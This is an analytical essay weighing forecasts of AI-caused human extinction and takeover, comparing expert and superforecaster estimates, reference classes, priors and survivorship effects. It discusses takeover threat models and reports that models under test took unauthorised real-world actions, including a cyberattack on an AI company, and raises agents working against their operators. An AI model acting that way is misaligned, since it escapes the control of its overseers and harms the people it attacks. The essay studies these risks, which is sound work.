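In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3%. The organisers counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts.

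The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to study the causes of the disagreement. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Two AI researchers gave much higher figures in 2026. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In November Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI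 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2100 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Worried group | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2100 | 20% | 0.3% |
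| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% | About 10% |

The last column spreads each risk evenly over its period to put the figures on one scale, though probably none of these forecasters would spread the risk that way. Hubinger's figure is about 200 times the superforecasters'.

Christiano's figure is for a different event, an AI takeover. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the lecture in which Christiano defined this as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but a takeover that killed nobody would still count.

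Christiano's figures also depend on what developers do. If AI development continues as fast as possible, Christiano considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip". A steady 10% a year would total only 27%, so the coin flip reflects faster development, a risk that grows after the first year, or both. Another part of the estimate, given in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists within a year if nobody slows down. Dividing 10% by one third suggests about a 30% chance that such AI would take over if it existed. This figure is rough because the one in three assumes no slowdown, while the 10% may allow for one.

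Hubinger's 10% also combines the chance that a dangerous system arrives with the chance that it kills everyone. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger thinks current models pose little risk and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself.

Other well-known figures are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is not a defined event. According to Axios, AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the median chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, but 10% when the question specified loss of human control over AI as the cause. One route to an outcome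 can't be more likely than all routes together, so many respondents probably hadn't made a careful estimate.

The format of the question can matter even more. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, the typical estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought experienced forecasters would be less affected by the format, but the organisers had not tested this.

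It is also unclear which group to trust. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on short-range questions. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to do the same for nuclear and biological risks, so part of the spread in AI estimates may come from general pessimism or optimism. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that two groups with excellent forecasting records, Samotsvety and Metaculus, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. However, two groups are a small sample, and the commenter shares their view.

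### Four proposed comparisons

Sceptics often compare forecasts of AI catastrophe with past predictions of doom. In 2010 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for years, put belief in a technological singularity in the same class as all beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave the class a success rate of 0%. If 200 such predictions have failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a chance of 1/202, or about 0.5%. But most of those predictions came from prophets who offered no evidence that anyone could check. Specialists' warnings about their own field would be a closer match. That class includes Szilard's fear that someone would build an atomic bomb, along with many false alarms, and nobody seems to have counted how often such warnings came true.

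Extinctions of species give a much lower figure. A mammal species lasts about a million years on average, which implies a risk of about 0.007% between now and 2100. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the 3/N rule puts the risk at no more than about 0.1% a century. These records cover natural dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. The philosopher Toby Ord uses them in *The Precipice* (2020) to estimate the total natural risk to humanity over the next century at about one in 10,000. He does not use them for AI, for which he guesses a risk of one in ten.

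In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite how much these changed society. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies since the domestication of plants, none of which caused human extinction. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1/26 (3.8%) chance that the next one will, which is higher than the domain experts' median. That estimate is implausibly high for a technology like the wheel, because 24 cases are too few to establish that a risk is small. The case for AI's safety therefore has to rest on reasons why such technologies are manageable.

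Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons mostly concern speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive at the pace of human and organisational change. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research and plan to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Aligning the models is only one of the many defences they want against AI risks, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

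This is a good argument against expecting sudden change in medicine or law, where somebody has to approve each new use. It is less reassuring about takeover, because an AI system that escaped human control would not ask for approval. It would still face some bottlenecks, though, because it would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people now provide.

The most alarming comparison is with more capable groups that displaced less capable ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions, and humans might be in the same position once machines are more intelligent than they are. At least four other human species, including the Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago, and all died out. With four extinctions in four cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that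 the next such group will die out.

Four cases is a very small sample, and scientists still dispute how much *Homo sapiens* had to do with those extinctions. Displacement doesn't always mean extinction. Gorillas still exist, and so do the indigenous peoples of the Americas, whose numbers fell by something like 90% after Europeans arrived. The more capable side also doesn't always win. Ethiopia, for example, defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. People remember successful conquests better than failed or abandoned ones, which makes the success rate look higher than it was.

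| Comparison | Past cases | Outcome | Starting probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | Average lifetime of a million years | Nearly all die out eventually | 0.007% by 2100 |
| Predictions of the end of the world | 200 (an illustrative number) | None came true | 0.5% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | None caused extinction | 3.8% |
| Other human species | At least 4 | All died out | 83% |

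The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Choosing any row as a starting point requires a judgment about what AI is, and that judgment affects the answer far more than any later evidence is likely to. The 83% applies only if AI systems become independent actors with their own goals, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

### The dispute over the outside view

Robin Hanson, the economist who divided the history of growth into hunting, farming and industry, argued for the outside view in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. He said that anyone can invent a plausible theory about an event that has never happened, so forecasters should prefer general ideas already tested on many familiar cases, such as what economists know about innovation and growth.

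Hanson's outside view led to a radical forecast: the world economy might double every few weeks if the next era followed the pattern of earlier ones. But Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's view that a single AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and gained a great deal from it, but trade and the spread of knowledge carried much of the benefit to other countries. This is a reason to expect many people and companies to share control of advanced AI. It is weaker evidence about whether humanity as a whole would keep control, because humans ran both the leading and the lagging countries.

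Yudkowsky replied in a 2010 essay that people use the outside view to end arguments. When two people choose different reference classes, one of them can declare that the outside view has settled the matter and treat any further discussion of details as a mistake. He argued that the experiments supporting the outside view drew the new case from the same set as the old ones, as when people predict how late they will finish their Christmas shopping from how late they finished in earlier years. He later proposed the rule that a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than they differ from one another.

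The rule is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute about AI. The wheel, printing and electricity differ greatly from one another, so Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that AI falls within their range. Their opponents can reply that none of those technologies pursued goals, and that this difference matters more than all the others. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's distinction is one of degree, since even this year's Christmas shopping is not a random draw from past years. Hanson's worry still applies, because anyone can protect a forecast from past evidence by calling the case unique.

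Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* opens with someone's argument that any attempt to understand AI rapidly overtaking human abilities must rely on the outside view, because nobody has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view depends on past examples. The post also lists what people call the outside view and what they call the inside view. The inside-view list includes having any model at all, relying on expertise, and deferring to a few trusted people. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI might transform the economy appears on both lists.

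Kokotajlo mainly objects that people use the good reputation of reference classes to justify other methods. For example, people often say that those who study AI risk are unusually inclined to worry about it, and then lower their own estimates of the risk. They pick the size of the reduction by intuition and ignore biases in the other direction, so the experiments on reference classes don't support the result.

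One reader defended the two terms as names for different styles of reasoning, looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. A critic of the ban proposed asking speakers what they mean by the phrase. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by the original advice. A third suggestion, to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", is probably the most useful here, because the four comparisons above are all outside views and differ by a factor of ten thousand.

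### Whether our time is likely to be special

A more general objection, which doesn't depend on particular past cases, is that people in many periods have thought their own time decisive, and nearly all of them must have been wrong. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* the philosopher William MacAskill expresses this idea as a probability. He suggests that before looking at the evidence, we should think ourselves no more likely than any other people, past or future, to be the most influential.

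If civilisation lasts another million years with a steady population, this century is one of 10,000, and the chance that it is the most influential is one in 10,000. A century in which humanity destroyed itself would presumably be the most influential, so the chance of extinction this century can hardly be higher than that. Raising one in 10,000 to Hubinger's 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,100.

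Ord replied that the prior should favour early times. Extinction can happen only once, and an early one prevents all later ones. If the risk is the same in every century, the first occurrence is therefore more likely to come early than late. Laplace's rule gives one prior of this kind. Let p be the unknown risk per century, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance that the event comes in the very next century is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives the risk for people who have already survived n centuries:

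1/(n + 2).

After 100 centuries of farming, the risk in the next century is 1/102, or about 1%.

| Prior | Assumption | Chance for this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every century | 10,000 years to come | 1% | 11 |
| Equal for every century | 1 million years to come | 0.01% | 1,100 |
| Equal for every century | 1 billion years to come | 0.00001% | 1.1 million |
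| Favours early centuries | Count from the first *Homo sapiens* | 0.03% | 330 |
| Favours early centuries | Count from the first farmers | 1% | 11 |
| Favours early centuries | Count from the Industrial Revolution | 20% | Already above 10% |

If one counts from the first farmers, the two approaches differ 100-fold for a million-year future and 100,000-fold for a billion-year future. MacAskill's prior depends on when civilisation will end, which nobody knows. The prior that favours early centuries avoids this problem, but it depends on when the counting starts. Counting from the first humans instead of the first factories changes the answer about 600-fold.

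MacAskill's prior also has a problem when used against forecasts of extinction, because it assumes a long future, which is the point in dispute. About 117 billion people have ever been born, and about 8 billion are alive now. If humanity ended this century, the people alive today would make up about 7% of everyone who ever lived, so it would not be much of a coincidence that they lived near the end.

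A prior that favours early times fits extinction, a one-off event, better than it fits influence. MacAskill argues that people's knowledge has grown over time, so later generations may be better placed than ours to shape the future. This is a good objection to using such a prior for influence, but it doesn't carry over to extinction.

Evidence that the present is unusual also narrows the gap. Karnofsky calculated that growth of 2% a year can't last more than about 82 centuries. If the most influential century is one of those, and each is equally likely, the chance that it is ours is about 1.2%, close to the figure for counting from the first farmers. Nobody knows whether fast growth and influence go together, but a link seems more plausible than assuming that a century of hunting and gathering was as likely to be decisive as one with nuclear weapons.

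A very low prior is sometimes easy to overcome. When a newspaper prints a winning lottery number, readers rightly believe it, even though the prior probability of that number winning was one in many millions, because a misprint would hardly ever produce that exact number. By contrast, people in many centuries have wrongly argued that their own time was decisive, so another such argument is weak evidence. Measurements of what AI systems can do would be stronger evidence.

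### What a record of no extinctions shows

Every prediction of human extinction so far has failed, but nobody would be alive to record a success. Because of this effect, called survivorship, people checking past predictions would find a 0% success rate even if 1% of all such predictions were bound to come true. That 0% is therefore much weaker evidence than the same rate would be for, say, predictions of earthquakes.

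Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the risk of extinction is 10% a century, and 1,000 safe ones, where it is close to zero. After 20 centuries, about 122 of the dangerous planets (0.9²⁰ is 12%) and nearly all the safe ones still have people on them. Everyone on these planets sees a history without extinction. Someone who treats their own existence as given learns nothing from that history and still thinks their planet is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Someone who counts the surviving planets finds that about 89% are safe. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right, and therefore about how much survival should reassure us.

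Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using records that do not depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon show how often large asteroids strike, and fossils show how long other mammal species lasted. Both suggest that natural risks are low, which supports the small figures in the species comparison, but neither gives any information about AI.

Disasters that leave survivors are also informative. Most nuclear wars would not kill everyone, so 81 years without one is evidence, though by the 3/N rule it shows only that the risk is probably below about 4% a year. AI companies have a much shorter record, which already includes incidents. Nolan reports that models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

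Christiano said in Toronto that the incidents of recent months were roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something very bad. They would be likely if a takeover were coming, but also fairly likely if companies were going to fix these faults over the next few years. If they were three times as likely in the first case, they would raise a 1% probability of takeover to about 3%. Similarly, the hundreds of mathematical results that, according to Constantin, helped change Christiano's mind are strong evidence that very capable AI is close but much weaker evidence that people will lose control of it.

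### What a comparison can still do

Comparisons work better on parts of the question than on the whole. A forecast of extinction from AI combines the chance that very capable AI arrives, the chance that people lose control of it, and the chance that this kills everyone. Trends in computing and test scores help estimate when such AI will arrive. Experiments on current models and the methods developers have are evidence about whether people can keep control. Patel reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence. Past cases of one group displacing another are most useful for the last part, because weaker groups have often lost control without dying out.

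Splitting a forecast this way can also expose an assumption, in this case the chance of extinction if labour-replacing AI arrives. Dividing the extinction forecasts by the earlier figures for such AI by 2070 (13% for superforecasters and 25% for experts) puts that chance at about 3% and 12%. These estimates are rough because the dates differ and the two expert medians come from different groups. The eightfold gap between superforecasters and experts therefore comes from a twofold disagreement about whether the AI will arrive and a fourfold disagreement about how dangerous it would be.

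Superforecasters have since brought forward their forecasts of AI progress. If they now gave a 60% chance that labour-replacing AI arrives, and still thought it had a 3% chance of causing extinction, their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk would rise to 1.8%. Anyone who quotes the 0.38% today is also relying on the superforecasters' 2022 view of how soon such AI would arrive.

Disagreements about the danger itself are harder to test. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 questions about the nearer future. Events that both groups expected have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they provide little evidence about which group is right. To get better evidence before 2100, forecasters would need near-term questions on which the groups disagree, such as whether AI agents will keep working against their operators after developers have tried to train the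 behaviour out of them.
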